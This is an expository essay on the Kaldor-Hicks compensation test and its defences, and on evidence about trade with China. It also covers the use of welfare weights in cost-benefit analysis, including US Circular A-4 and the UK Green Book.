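Kaldor himself proposed a division of labour, writing in 1939 that his argument justified Pigou's practice of splitting welfare economics into a part about production and a part about distribution. *Welfare Economics* argues that people can count bottles of wine and bolts of cloth without sharing any values, but must appeal to values to decide who should have them. Politicians are therefore responsible if the goods are distributed badly.

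This defence requires that economists can measure efficiency without judging distribution, and that somebody else attends to distribution. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner stated both assumptions. In 2001 he wrote that the Kaldor-Hicks approach can be used "with a good conscience" to the extent that distributive justice is the responsibility of some other branch of government, provided that a larger pie is a social value however it is divided.

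The assumption that someone else will attend to distribution is often false. *Welfare Economics* compares an economist who relies on it to a surgeon who opens a conscious patient's chest and blames the anaesthetist for oversleeping. The American economist Harold Hotelling, who had used the idea of compensation in 1938, conceded that imperfect politics might be a reason to revise his recommendations, and the same reason applies to an economist who knows that parliament will not compensate the losers.

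Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, disputes the other assumption, that economists can measure efficiency separately from distribution. He uses an example from a textbook by David Friedman. Mary has an apple that she values at 50 cents. John values it at $1 and buys it for 75 cents. Measured in money, transferring the apple adds 50 cents of value, and transferring the 75 cents adds none. The apple therefore seems to be a matter of efficiency and the payment a matter of distribution. Friedman remarks that the gain would be just as large if John stole the apple.

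Ellerman then measures the same exchange in apples. A dollar is worth one apple to John and two apples to Mary. The 75 cents John pays is therefore worth three quarters of an apple to him and one and a half apples to Mary, so the payment adds three quarters of an apple. The apple is worth one apple to each of them, so transferring it adds nothing. The table also shows the result in nuts, using invented values of five nuts per apple for John and four for Mary.

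| Unit | Value added by moving the apple to John | Value added by moving 75 cents to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 50 cents | 0 |
| Apples | 0 | ¾ of an apple |
| Nuts | 1 nut | 2¼ nuts |

An economist who measured value in apples could recommend on grounds of efficiency that John give Mary 75 cents, and leave it to politicians to decide whether he should get the apple. Ellerman explains that a dollar is worth one dollar to everybody only because dollars are the unit. He compares the mistake to marking off a line with a yardstick and then measuring the line with the same yardstick to check whether the yardstick has shrunk. If value is measured in nuts, which do not change hands, both parts of the exchange add value. The economist then cannot set either part aside as mere distribution and can recommend only the whole exchange, which is a Pareto improvement.

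When John buys an apple from Mary for 75 cents, the Kaldor test treats the transfer of the apple and the transfer of the money alike. If compensation can take any form, each transfer on its own is a potential Pareto improvement, because the other could compensate the person who loses by it.

Ellerman goes too far in holding that the fallacy affects every use of Kaldor-Hicks analysis. John and Mary value an apple differently because they have not yet traded. Suppose instead that both already buy apples at a market price of 60 cents. Then 75 cents would buy either of them one and a quarter apples, so the payment would add nothing to their combined total measured in apples, just as it adds nothing measured in money. For small changes in goods that everybody buys at the same prices, the choice of unit does not affect the verdict. But many policies concern things that people cannot buy at a common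 price, such as quiet, clean air or a job in their home town.

Even if every unit gives the same verdict, someone who concludes that it does not matter whether John pays again relies on premise 4, the claim that the outcome without compensation is no worse than the outcome with it.

### Leaving distribution to the income tax

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made this division of labour more precise in 1979, arguing that a government's distributional aims should affect its taxes but not its choice of programmes. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a similar argument about legal rules in 1994. Without denying that distribution matters, they argued that an income tax can achieve the same redistribution as an inefficient rule with less loss of efficiency.

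Suppose half the population earns £20,000 a year and half earns £80,000. A court can choose an efficient rule about accidents or a rule that is better for the poor. Compared with the efficient rule, the second is worth £100 a year to each lower earner and costs each higher earner £300. A court that cares about the poor might choose the second rule. If it chooses the efficient rule instead, the legislature can raise the tax on an income of £80,000 by £300 and cut the tax on an income of £20,000 by £100. Everyone is then as well off as under the second rule, and the Treasury has £200 left over for each pair of higher and lower earners.

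The rule that favours the poor discourages work just as much as higher taxes do. Someone on £20,000 who is thinking of training for the better-paid job would give up £100 and pay £300 in either case. Unlike the tax, the rule also distorts the behaviour it governs, such as how carefully people drive.

The same reasoning applies to a project that harms the poor. If a project costs each lower earner £100 and is worth £300 to each higher earner, the government can adopt it together with the same change in taxes. The combination leaves everyone as well off as before, gives nobody a new reason to work less, and again leaves £200 per pair to share.

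This result depends on four conditions:

- People with the same income gain or lose the same amount from the project.
- The project does not change how people value time off compared with the things they can buy.
- The government can adjust taxes at every level of income without great expense.
- It actually makes the adjustment.

The condition about time off fails for some projects, such as a free beach that makes a day off more attractive or a faster commuter train that makes a day at work less tiring. Either could change how much people work even if the tax change exactly offset its value at every income. Economists can allow for such effects if they know their size.

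People who have the same income but fare differently are harder to deal with. Suppose that, among people who earn £30,000, one in ten loses £1,000 a year from cheaper imports and the others each gain £200, for an average gain of £80. An income tax that collects £80 from each of them leaves nine people £120 better off and the tenth £1,080 worse off. The tax preserves the balance between income groups, but it cannot single out the person who lost.

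Existing taxes and benefits automatically offset part of a loss that takes the form of lower earnings. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, for example, a worker whose pay falls by £1,000 loses only £700 after tax. Kaplow and Shavell could add that an inefficient legal rule would often target the losers no better than the income tax does. That reply is fair if the alternative is another broad rule, but less convincing if it is a slower or smaller reform that would do the losers less harm.

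If the government never adjusts the tax, it is not adopting the only package that the argument supports. In the example, each lower earner would be £100 worse off and each higher earner £300 better off, and someone would still have to judge whether that is an improvement.

Legislatures fail to act for many reasons, including lack of time and lobbying by people who have gained, so a defender cannot infer that a legislature that leaves taxes alone is content with the new distribution. Lee Anne Fennell and Richard McAdams argued in 2016 that the political difficulty of redistribution depends on the method. A tax change that is more efficient in theory may therefore be impossible to pass even when a redistributive legal rule could pass.

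*The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments* (Glick and Lozada, 2025) criticises a leading graduate textbook for supposing that a central authority redistributes wealth to maximise social welfare. Glick and Lozada call this "a deeply unserious assumption", though they praise the textbook for stating it openly. The assumption is harmless in a theorem, but an economist who advises a real government needs some evidence that the authority exists and will redistribute. Without it, the economist has to compare the likely outcomes of the options, and a less efficient project that does less harm to the poor may be the better choice.

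### Gains and losses over many projects

The drivers on the bypass may never compensate the café owner, but she may gain from a new hospital or a cheaper railway. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community made every possible change to production that passed the compensation test, and no others, there was a "strong probability" that almost everyone would eventually be better off than under some different principle. Hotelling had predicted in 1938 that if the benefits of public works were spread roughly at random, most people in every part of the country would gain from the programme as a whole.

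In an interview late in his life, which Glick and Lozada quote, Samuelson attributed this belief to most economists of all ages and called it "a vague law of large numbers". A calculation with invented figures makes it less vague. Suppose that each project is equally likely to give a person +3 or −2, and that the result of one project does not affect the next. Each project is then worth 0.5 on average. After 100 projects, a person who has gained from k of them has a total of

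3k − 2(100 − k) = 5k − 200.

The average total is +50, and only someone who gains from 39 projects or fewer ends up with a net loss.

| Number of projects | Average total | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | +5 | 17% |
| 50 | +25 | 6% |
| 100 | +50 | 2% |

Two per cent of a large country is still a lot of people, but most of them would have lost little. For the great majority, real gains from some projects outweigh real losses from others, so this argument does not rest on hypothetical compensation.

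The favourable result depends on each person's gains and losses being independent from one project to the next. Someone who loses every time ends with −200, however well other people do. Less extreme patterns can also leave many people worse off. Suppose half the population has a 70 per cent chance of gaining from each project and the other half has a 30 per cent chance. The average total is still +50, but the expected total is +150 for each person in the favoured half and −50 for each person in the other half. About 98 per cent of the disadvantaged half end with a net loss. Carrying out more projects makes a net loss more likely for them, because by the law of large numbers their average result per project tends towards its expected value, which is negative.

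The size of the losses also matters. Suppose each project gives everyone +1, except that one person in a thousand, chosen at random, loses 500. After 100 projects the average total is again about +50, but nearly one person in ten has had at least one such loss and is about 400 or more worse off than at the start. Losing a livelihood is more like one of these large losses than a series of small setbacks.

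Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, base their whole defence of cost-benefit analysis on the long run. They argue that governments should adopt every project whose benefits exceed its costs, and they judge this rule by how it affects people across all the projects together. To test it, they simulated thousands of sets of up to 100 projects. A randomly chosen part of the population shared the benefits of each project, and everyone paid towards the costs in proportions based on American income tax.

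In the simulations, about 90 per cent of people typically gained overall after only about 20 projects. Further projects did not raise this share, because the richest tenth paid about 70 per cent of the costs and were no more likely than anyone else to receive benefits. When everyone paid an equal share, most simulations left nobody with a net loss. Even with errors in the analysis so serious that a project had a 40 per cent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 per cent of people gained overall.

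Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that real projects do not spread their benefits at random, so they ran simulations in which winning once made a person more likely to win again. When each result changed a person's weight in the next draw by less than 10 per cent, 91 per cent of the simulations still left at least nine tenths of people ahead. When the changes could be up to 30 per cent, only 60 per cent of the simulations did. They also think it reasonable to believe that more projects will favour the rich, because rich people are willing to pay more.

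Two features of the simulations make the results look better than a real government could expect. Zerbe and Scott drew each project's cost at random between zero and just under its benefit, so in the basic version benefits are about twice the average cost. People in the simulations can also lose only by paying more in tax than they receive in benefits, not by losing a job, a home or a business. The simulations therefore provide evidence about whether taxpayers get value for money, but very little about losses like the café owner's.

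Being better off than in a world with no projects is also a low standard, since a government could carry out the same projects and compensate those who lose most. Zerbe and Scott reply that finding the losers, measuring their losses and paying them normally costs so much that any net gain disappears. Where that is true, the gainers could not have compensated the losers, and the project fails the Kaldor test once these costs are counted. Zerbe and Scott suggest instead that governments choose later projects partly to benefit people who lost from earlier ones. This would make the long-run defence more reliable, because governments would compensate losers deliberately rather than leave it to chance.

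*Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* is more pessimistic and argues that the systematic pursuit of wealth can make everyone worse off, because wealth and welfare are different things. The reform that left Ann with coffee and Ben with tea is a simple example, since it passed a compensation test but made everybody worse off. Applying a test repeatedly does not correct a fault in what it measures, although it does average out bad luck.

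### Consent in advance

Posner (1980) argued in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law* that someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has consented to the loss, as long as there was no fraud or duress. He thought many people who lose from efficient changes are in a similar position. When a factory leaves a town and land there falls in value, the landowners receive nothing at the time. But if they had known when they bought the land that the factory might leave, they would have paid less for it, and the lower price would have compensated them in advance.

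Posner applied the same reasoning to the law of accidents. Under a negligence rule, drivers who injure someone pay only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay in any case. Suppose the negligence rule is cheaper overall, so that drivers spend less on insurance of all kinds. A driver hurt when nobody was careless gets no damages, but has benefited from cheaper insurance. Posner concluded that drivers would have agreed to the rule beforehand.

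This is a better argument than an appeal to what people would have accepted, provided the earlier benefit is real. If the tenants' lease had allowed the owner to fence the pasture, and they had paid less rent for that reason, they would have little cause to complain when the fence went up. But a lower price compensates only those who buy after the risk becomes known. If land fell in value in 1840 because repeal of the Corn Laws looked likely, someone who bought it in 1841 was compensated by the lower price, but the person who owned it when the price fell received nothing for the loss.

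Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, objected that Posner had confused consent with self-interest. The negligence rule may have been in a driver's interest before the accident, but that does not mean the driver agreed to it. As in Dworkin's poker example, the rule needs a justification of its own, and that justification has to hold for each person affected. A pedestrian who owns no car, for instance, faces the risk of injury but saves nothing on motor insurance.

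Jules Coleman, replying in the same year, pointed out that compensation and consent are different. A thief who takes a car and leaves its full price in the garage has compensated the owner without the owner's consent. A gambler who loses has consented to the risk but is not compensated for the loss. Evidence that people received something in advance therefore does not show that they agreed.

One could defend the argument by appealing to what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Suppose the owner and the ten tenants voted on the fence, each with an equal chance of being any of the eleven. The fence raises their average income by about 1.8. But if their wellbeing varies with the logarithm of income, the fence lowers their average wellbeing, and they would vote against it. They would accept it only if they were indifferent to risk and so cared only about average income.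 Pi and Parisi (2023) defend wealth maximisation by imagining a risk-neutral chooser of this kind, but people who buy insurance are not risk-neutral.

Posner rejected this defence, complaining that choosing from behind such ignorance "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive" (quoted in Hammond 1982, *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*). His own argument concerns people who already know their abilities and what they own, and it is weakest for those who have little of either. Someone with no land and few skills has little prospect of gaining from rules that maximise wealth, and so receives little compensation in advance. Posner accepted that people who cannot earn a decent minimum are entitled to no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with wealth cares about them. Hammond finds this ethically unacceptable.

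Hammond also quotes Posner's answer to the worry that a cruel person's pleasure might outweigh the victims' suffering. Under wealth maximisation, Posner wrote, the victims have rights, and the cruel person must pay them "whatever compensation they demand". This protects the victims only because they are paid, so it does not help defend a policy that does not compensate its losers.

### What workers received when Chinese imports grew

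The tax, long-run and consent defences all include claims about what happens to losers, and researchers can check some of these claims. They have focused particularly on trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how growth in imports from China between 1990 and 2007 affected 722 local labour markets covering the mainland United States.

Places were more exposed if they had more jobs in industries that competed with Chinese goods, such as furniture or toys. Autor and colleagues divided the growth of imports in each industry among places according to their share of the industry's jobs, and expressed the result in dollars per worker. Imports might also have grown because American demand changed, so to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity to export, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

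In places where exposure rose by an extra $1,000 per worker, annual wage and salary income fell by about $549 per working-age adult relative to other places, while government transfers rose by about $58 a year per resident. If about two thirds of residents are of working age, the transfers come to nearly $90 per working-age adult, or roughly a sixth of the lost earnings. Most of the money came through general programmes such as medical benefits, retirement pensions and disability insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for only 23 cents per resident.

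The study compares places with each other, so it does not measure the overall gain or loss to the United States, and it largely misses the benefit of cheaper goods to buyers everywhere. The transfers also went to residents of the affected places, who were not necessarily the people who had lost their jobs. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that taxes and benefits ordinarily compensate for the losses from an efficient change.

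The affected places did not soon make up their losses in other ways either. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that import competition had levelled off around 2010 but was still holding down employment and income per head in the more exposed places in 2019. Some individuals may have recovered by moving or changing occupation. But the long-run defence depends on people having independent chances of gaining, and the residents of a place that keeps losing for a decade do not have them. The consent defence also fails unless the workers were paid more in the 1980s because they and their employers foresaw the competition.

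Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that economists had reason to expect such losses. According to a theorem that Wolfgang Stolper and Samuelson proved in 1941, opening a country to trade lowers the real income of whichever factor of production is relatively scarce there. Glick and Lozada regard US manufacturing labour around 1990 as such a factor, because it was scarce compared with labour in China. They acknowledge that newer models are more realistic. But if the theorem is even roughly right, successive trade agreements will tend to harm the same group, like the person in the earlier calculation who loses every time.

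One explanation for economists' confidence in free trade is a diagram in introductory textbooks. In Samuelson and Nordhaus's *Economics*, the diagram shows that removing a tariff raises consumption from 250 units to 300 and reduces domestic production from 150 to 100. Buyers' gains exceed the combined losses of domestic firms and the Treasury. The diagram shows only the market for the product, so it leaves out any fall in the wages of workers who lose their jobs.

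Glick and Lozada also quote two of the founders against the textbook argument. In 1975 Hicks wrote that it was not apparent that "potential welfare" was "anything in which we have any reason to be interested". Samuelson, in his late interview, found it very unclear whether the gainers' ability to compensate the losers matters if they don't do it. Glick and Lozada conclude that economists should report how trade affects different groups and leave the verdict to public debate. They break this rule themselves when they assert that inequality has "devastating consequences for human well-being".

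Economists still overwhelmingly favour free trade. In a 2012 survey that Glick and Lozada cite, no one on a panel of prominent economists disagreed that it improves efficiency and brings long-run gains larger than any losses. Defenders can also point out that tariffs harm people without compensating them, because everyone who buys the protected goods pays more. An economist who won't endorse free trade because it harms some people should reject tariffs for the same reason.

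A stronger reply uses estimates of what consumers gained. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, found that trade with China lowered American consumer prices substantially, and more so for the kinds of goods poorer households buy. They put the gain to consumers at about $400,000 for each job displaced. If these findings are right, the case for trade does not require ignoring its effects on the poor.

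Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi (2023) estimated in *Slicing the Pie* that Chinese competition raised average welfare in the United States, but that some groups lost as much as five times the average gain. When they gave more weight to people who were worse off, the overall gain was only slightly smaller. This answers Glick and Lozada because it weighs the losses instead of setting them aside. But it makes the interpersonal comparisons that Kaldor wanted to avoid, and a critic could still reject it on the grounds that some losses are too severe for many small gains to outweigh.

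None of these replies explains why the workers received so little. On Jaravel and Sager's estimate, consumers gained enough to cover many years of wages for every displaced worker, so the growth of trade with China would pass the Kaldor test by a wide margin. The United States could have afforded to compensate the workers far more than it did.

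## Willingness to pay and welfare weights in cost-benefit analysis

To find out whether American consumers could have compensated the workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, economists had to express both groups' gains and losses in money and compare the totals. Government analysts do the same for roads, pollution limits and safety rules in cost-benefit analysis. Leiserson writes in *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 policy proposal, that the White House has required cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s.

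### From a policy to a net benefit

An analyst first predicts what would happen without the policy, then lists the policy's effects and estimates each in its own units, such as hours of travel or decibels of noise. The analyst then values each effect in money, using willingness to pay for gains and willingness to accept for losses. Analysts infer these amounts from market prices, from behaviour (such as how much less people pay for a house beside a busy road) or from surveys. Finally, the analyst discounts the amounts that fall in later years and adds everything up to get the policy's net benefit.

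The table does this for one year of a bypass, with invented figures.

| Effect | People affected | Value to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster journeys | 4,000 drivers | Would pay £60 | +£240,000 |
| Less noise on the old road | 100 households | Would pay £300 | +£30,000 |
| More noise near the new road | 50 households | Would accept £1,000 | −£50,000 |
| Lost trade | 1 café owner | Would accept £20,000 | −£20,000 |
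| Building and upkeep | Taxpayers | | −£150,000 |
| **Net benefit** | | | **+£50,000** |

If the government charged each driver a £20 toll and nobody changed their route, the drivers would lose £80,000 and the Treasury would gain the same amount, so the net benefit would not change. Analysts call such payments transfers and usually let them cancel out. When they do, they accept premise 4, that it makes no difference to society whether the gainers or the losers end up with the money.

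Leiserson shows that under this convention almost any rule that raises revenue or redistributes income will fail a cost-benefit test, because the analysis counts the rule's administrative costs but not the money it is meant to move. In 2024 the US Treasury announced a series of actions against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration later proposed to reverse one part of the plan, the only material economic effect in its analysis was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. The analysis excluded the lost tax revenue because it was a transfer. Leiserson estimates that roughly half the rules subject to White House review between 2002 and 2023 were transfer rules, and proposes exempting them from formal cost-benefit analysis.

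### Where the sum departs from the Kaldor test

In the bypass example, the drivers and the households on the old road would pay £270,000 in total, and everyone else would need £220,000 to be no worse off. The gainers could apparently compensate the losers and keep £50,000. Economists therefore treat the calculation as an application of the Kaldor test, although it is only an approximate one.

One reason is Boadway's paradox, in which the surplus disappears once payments change prices, though a bypass is too small for this to matter much. The cost of making the payments could matter more, because someone would have to identify the 50 households, measure the café's losses and collect money from 4,000 drivers. If that cost more than £50,000 a year, the gainers could not compensate the losers in practice, although the published net benefit would still be positive.

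Analysts also rarely know what the particular people affected would pay, so they often use an average. Suppose £60 is the national average but the drivers on this road are poorer and would pay only £40. Their total falls to £160,000, and the bypass fails the Kaldor test by £30,000. An analyst who uses the national average will still approve it. Approving the bypass may well be fairer, but the decision is no longer based on what the gainers could pay.

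### The weights in an unweighted sum

How much people would pay for a benefit depends on how much they want it and how much money they have. The landowner has an income of 10,000 and the ten tenants have 100 each, and we again assume that wellbeing varies with the logarithm of income. The government can build a footpath either past the owner's house or past the tenants' cottages. Anyone living beside it would gain the same amount of wellbeing, 0.01 on the logarithmic scale. Each person would pay about 1 per cent of their income for this gain, which is about 100 for the owner and 1 for each tenant.

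The ten tenants together would pay about 10, so the unweighted sum favours the owner's house by ten to one, even though the path past the cottages would produce ten times as much wellbeing.

The same thing happens with any small benefit, because

money value of a benefit ≈ gain in wellbeing ÷ wellbeing from one extra unit of money.

Willingness to pay for a small gain is roughly the gain in wellbeing divided by the wellbeing the person would get from an extra unit of money. This divisor is smaller for rich people, so the same gain in wellbeing converts into a larger sum of money. Because the owner's divisor is one-hundredth of a tenant's, an analyst who adds up the sums without adjusting them gives the owner's wellbeing 100 times the weight of a tenant's. A follower of Robbins can refuse to compare the owner's wellbeing with a tenant's, but then cannot say either that the total favours the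 owner or that it treats them equally.

### Paying to prevent a loss or accepting payment for it

A loser's wealth affects the result less if the analyst uses willingness to accept instead of willingness to pay, because the compensation people require can exceed what they own. Suppose a quarry would earn its owners £120,000 a year and disturb 200 households. Each household would pay at most £400 a year to prevent it, but would accept no less than £900 a year to tolerate it. The quarry passes the compensation test if the households' losses are measured by willingness to pay, which totals at most £80,000 a year, but fails if they are measured by willingness to accept, which totals at least £180,000.

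If the households have a right to quiet, their loss is valued at £180,000 and the quarry's net benefit is −£60,000. If the company has a right to dig, their loss is valued at the £80,000 they would pay to stop it, and the net benefit is +£40,000. Limited incomes explain only part of the difference between the two valuations. Choi (2023), a law professor who defends efficiency analysis, also points to loss aversion, the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would have paid to get it.

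The Kaldor test gives a definite result here, but it favours the status quo. The company cannot afford to compensate the households, so a proposal to open the quarry fails. Once the quarry is open, a proposal to close it also fails, because the households cannot afford to compensate the company.

Some critics conclude that efficiency is incoherent because there is no neutral baseline from which to measure gains and losses. One of Neil Buchanan's examples, which Choi cites, is adverse possession, a rule under which someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough becomes its owner. The rule decides who owns the land, so an analyst judging whether it is efficient cannot determine ownership independently of the rule.

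Choi replies that the most widely discussed forms of efficiency do not depend on any particular baseline, and that those that do can still approximate sounder measures that are harder to calculate. This defence is reasonable when different baselines give similar totals, as they do for most small changes. In the quarry case, the analyst should report both totals and explain that the verdict depends on who has the right. Kaldor and Hicks could not have used the approximation argument because, as Choi notes, it will not persuade people who reject interpersonal comparisons. It is meant for those who accept them in principle but find them too demanding in practice.

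### Welfare weights

An analyst who accepts interpersonal comparisons can make them openly by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a welfare weight:

w = (reference income ÷ own income)^ε.

The reference income is usually the national median, so a household with that income has a weight of 1. The power ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ε is 1.4, a 1 per cent rise in income lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1.4 per cent. A power of 0 gives everyone a weight of 1, which produces the unweighted sum, and a power of 1 corresponds to the logarithms used earlier.

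In the fence example, the median income is 100, the income of each tenant. With a power of 1.4, each tenant's weight is 1 and the owner's is (100 ÷ 10,000)^1.4, or about 0.0016, so a unit of money to a tenant counts about 631 times as much as a unit to the owner. After weighting, the owner's gain of 120 is worth 0.19 and the tenants' losses are worth 100, so the fence fails the weighted test by a wide margin.

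Any power above about 0.04 reverses the unweighted result for the fence, so the exact power hardly matters there. In other cases, the choice of power determines whether a project passes. Suppose a project gives £200 to someone with an income of £60,000 and imposes a £100 loss on someone with an income of £30,000. The weighted gain and loss are equal at a power of 1, so the project passes at 0.6 and fails at 1.4.

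The next table shows the weights for a country with a median household income of $75,000. American officials chose a power of 1.4 in 2023, and the current British figure is 1.3.

| Household income | Power 1 | Power 1.3 | Power 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3.00 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| $50,000 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
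| $1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Fixed weights are accurate only for small changes. At a weight of 0.0016, the owner would have to gain about 63,100 to outweigh the tenants' loss of 100. But each extra unit of income adds less utility as the owner gets richer, and a power above 1 puts a ceiling on the utility money can provide. The utility function behind the power of 1.4 is −y^(−0.4) ÷ 0.4, where y is income. An owner with 10,000 is only 0.063 below the ceiling, while the tenants together lose 0.171 when their incomes fall from 100 to 90, so no gain to the owner could make up for their loss. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a gain of about 18,700 would be enough. Anyone who thinks that a large enough gain to the owner would outweigh a 10 per cent fall in ten people's incomes has a reason to prefer a lower power.

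### Social welfare functions

Weights are a simpler substitute for the method Adler recommends in his essay for The Regulatory Review. The analyst describes each possible outcome as a list of numbers, one for each person's wellbeing, and ranks the lists with a social welfare function. A utilitarian function adds up the numbers, while a prioritarian function gives extra weight to gains for people whose wellbeing is low, even after accounting for money mattering more to them.

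Suppose a prioritarian measures each person's wellbeing by the logarithm of their income and adds up the square roots. The owner's wellbeing is 9.21 and a tenant's is 4.61. A utilitarian using the same measure would count an extra unit of money for a tenant 100 times as much as one for the owner. The prioritarian would count it about 141 times as much, because prioritarians give more weight to gains in wellbeing for people who have less of it. The figure of 141 depends on which level of wellbeing counts as zero, so the prioritarian has to choose that level too. A single weight of 141 would combine an estimate of how much money matters to people with a moral view about how much priority to give the worse off.

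Adler rejects the appeal to unpaid compensation and thinks cost-benefit analysis is better understood as a proxy for a social welfare function. Unweighted analysis approximates the utilitarian function reasonably well if winners and losers are alike in income and in the other things that affect their wellbeing. Adding weights can make it approximate either a utilitarian or a prioritarian function.

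The method requires numbers that are comparable between people, and Adler describes two ways of getting them. His own, which builds on Harsanyi's work, rescales the numbers that represent each person's choices among lotteries. Marc Fleurbaey instead proposes "equivalent income". Suppose a woman in poor health earns £30,000 and would give up £8,000 of it to be healthy. If good health is the reference point, her equivalent income is £22,000, and she counts as worse off than a healthy person who earns £25,000. Under weights based on income alone, she would count as better off.

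Adler acknowledges that specifying a social welfare function requires many moral choices, but he argues that using ordinary cost-benefit analysis is not neutral either. The footpath example supports his point, since an official who refused to choose any weights would still have built the path past the owner's house.

### Circular A-4

In the United States, the choice of weights became a matter of official policy. A 1993 order by President Clinton requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work and issues the guidance, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. For twenty years the main guidance was Circular A-4 of September 2003, in which OMB asked agencies to add up benefits and costs without weights and to describe separately who gained and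 who lost.

On 9 November 2023 OMB replaced Circular A-4 with a version that allowed weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) sets out the details. OMB recommended the formula above with a power of 1.4, though agencies could choose another figure. Agencies could present the weighted total as their main estimate unless it was less informative about a regulation's effects on welfare. They always had to publish the unweighted total too. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

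The government rescinded the 2023 circular in two steps, so accounts differ on whether this happened in January or February 2025. An executive order of 31 January, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the head of OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in a memorandum that the White House lists under 12 February. OMB had put the same welfare weights into Circular A-94, its guidance on federal programmes in general, and on 8 April its director, Russell Vought, restored the 1992 version of that document too.

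The White House list includes no further memorandum on Circular A-4 up to late June 2026, so agencies appear to be working under the 2003 guidance again. The Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of its proposed changes to oil and gas rules, *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October, follows the older pattern. It reports the total increase in monetised economic surplus and has a separate chapter on economic and distributional effects, with sections on energy markets and employment.

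Economists and lawyers still disagree about what should come next. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating the 2003 text, with some caveats. He was one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB.

### Weights in Britain

British officials may still use weights. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's current guidance on public spending, gives the same formula with a power of 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must show weighted and unweighted estimates side by side. The Treasury expects a full analysis of how a policy affects different groups' welfare only when redistribution is an aim of the policy or the distributional effects are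 highly significant.

Even within the Treasury, the power used for welfare weights differs from the one used for discounting. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes a power of 1.0 for consumption, although it cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If both numbers describe how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, it is hard to see why they should depend on whether the richer person is alive today or in thirty years.

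The housing ministry, MHCLG, advises that weights are most relevant to policies that benefit people on low incomes more than those on high incomes. Analysts who followed this advice strictly would weight a housing scheme for the poor but not the landowner's fence, so weights would help to justify policies that favour the poor without counting against policies that harm them. If the comparison of welfare between rich and poor behind the weights is sound, it applies equally to both kinds of policy.

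It can also be difficult to tell whose gains to weight. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers benefits that pass from one market to another. For example, if a faster bus service makes a poor district more attractive and rents rise, some of the passengers' gain goes to their landlords. An analyst who gave the whole gain a poor passenger's weight would overstate the benefit.

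### Viscusi's objections

The economist Kip Viscusi reviewed the draft circular for OMB and opposed the welfare weights. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis also opposed them in a letter to OMB, but supported better reporting of who gains and loses. Viscusi makes the fullest case against the weights in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not ...* (2024).

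He argues first that weighted analysis is a wasteful way to help the poor. A household with an income of $25,000 might own a house worth $25,000. After weighting, the house counts as $116,400, so the government could justify spending almost that much to save it from a flood. If the government instead let the flood destroy the house and paid the household $70,700, the household would be $45,700 ahead, and taxpayers would save $45,700 compared with the most they might have spent.

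But the household benefits only if it gets the money. If the government can pay cash, the analyst should include cash among the options, and the weights will favour it, because $70,700 in cash is worth more to the household than a house that costs $25,000. If the government will not pay, the choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing, and Viscusi's cheaper alternative is another hypothetical payment. His wider recommendation to leave redistribution to taxes and benefits likewise depends on whether legislators act.

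In a second example, Viscusi supposes that a natural disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the houses on a block, and that each household's income equals the value of its house. The table extends his figures.

| Houses on the block | Unweighted value of protection | Weighted value of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two worth $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,764 |
| One worth $50,000 and one worth $400,000 | $4,500 | $1,266 |

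If protecting either block would cost taxpayers of median income $1,400, the weighted analysis supports protecting the block with two poorer households, but not the mixed block. Viscusi finds it bizarre that a poor household should lose protection because a richer one lives next door. The unweighted analysis supports protecting the poor household only if it has a rich neighbour, which is odd in the opposite way. The example does not favour either analysis, because any method that values a shared benefit by adding up individual amounts makes one person's protection depend on who else is there.

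Viscusi's complaint about the evidence is harder to answer. OMB cited six lines of evidence for its power of 1.4, and he says that no researcher could reproduce how it combined them. A survey of earlier estimates had produced 1.6, but OMB set that figure aside because the survey included 75 duplicates. Febrizio and colleagues report OMB's defence that 1.4 came from the most comprehensive survey of the literature and did not depend on modelling choices. The formula also assumes that everybody has the same utility function. Researchers can estimate how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as one person's income rises, but their methods do not show whether a dollar matters more to one person than to another with the same income, which is the problem Robbins raised.

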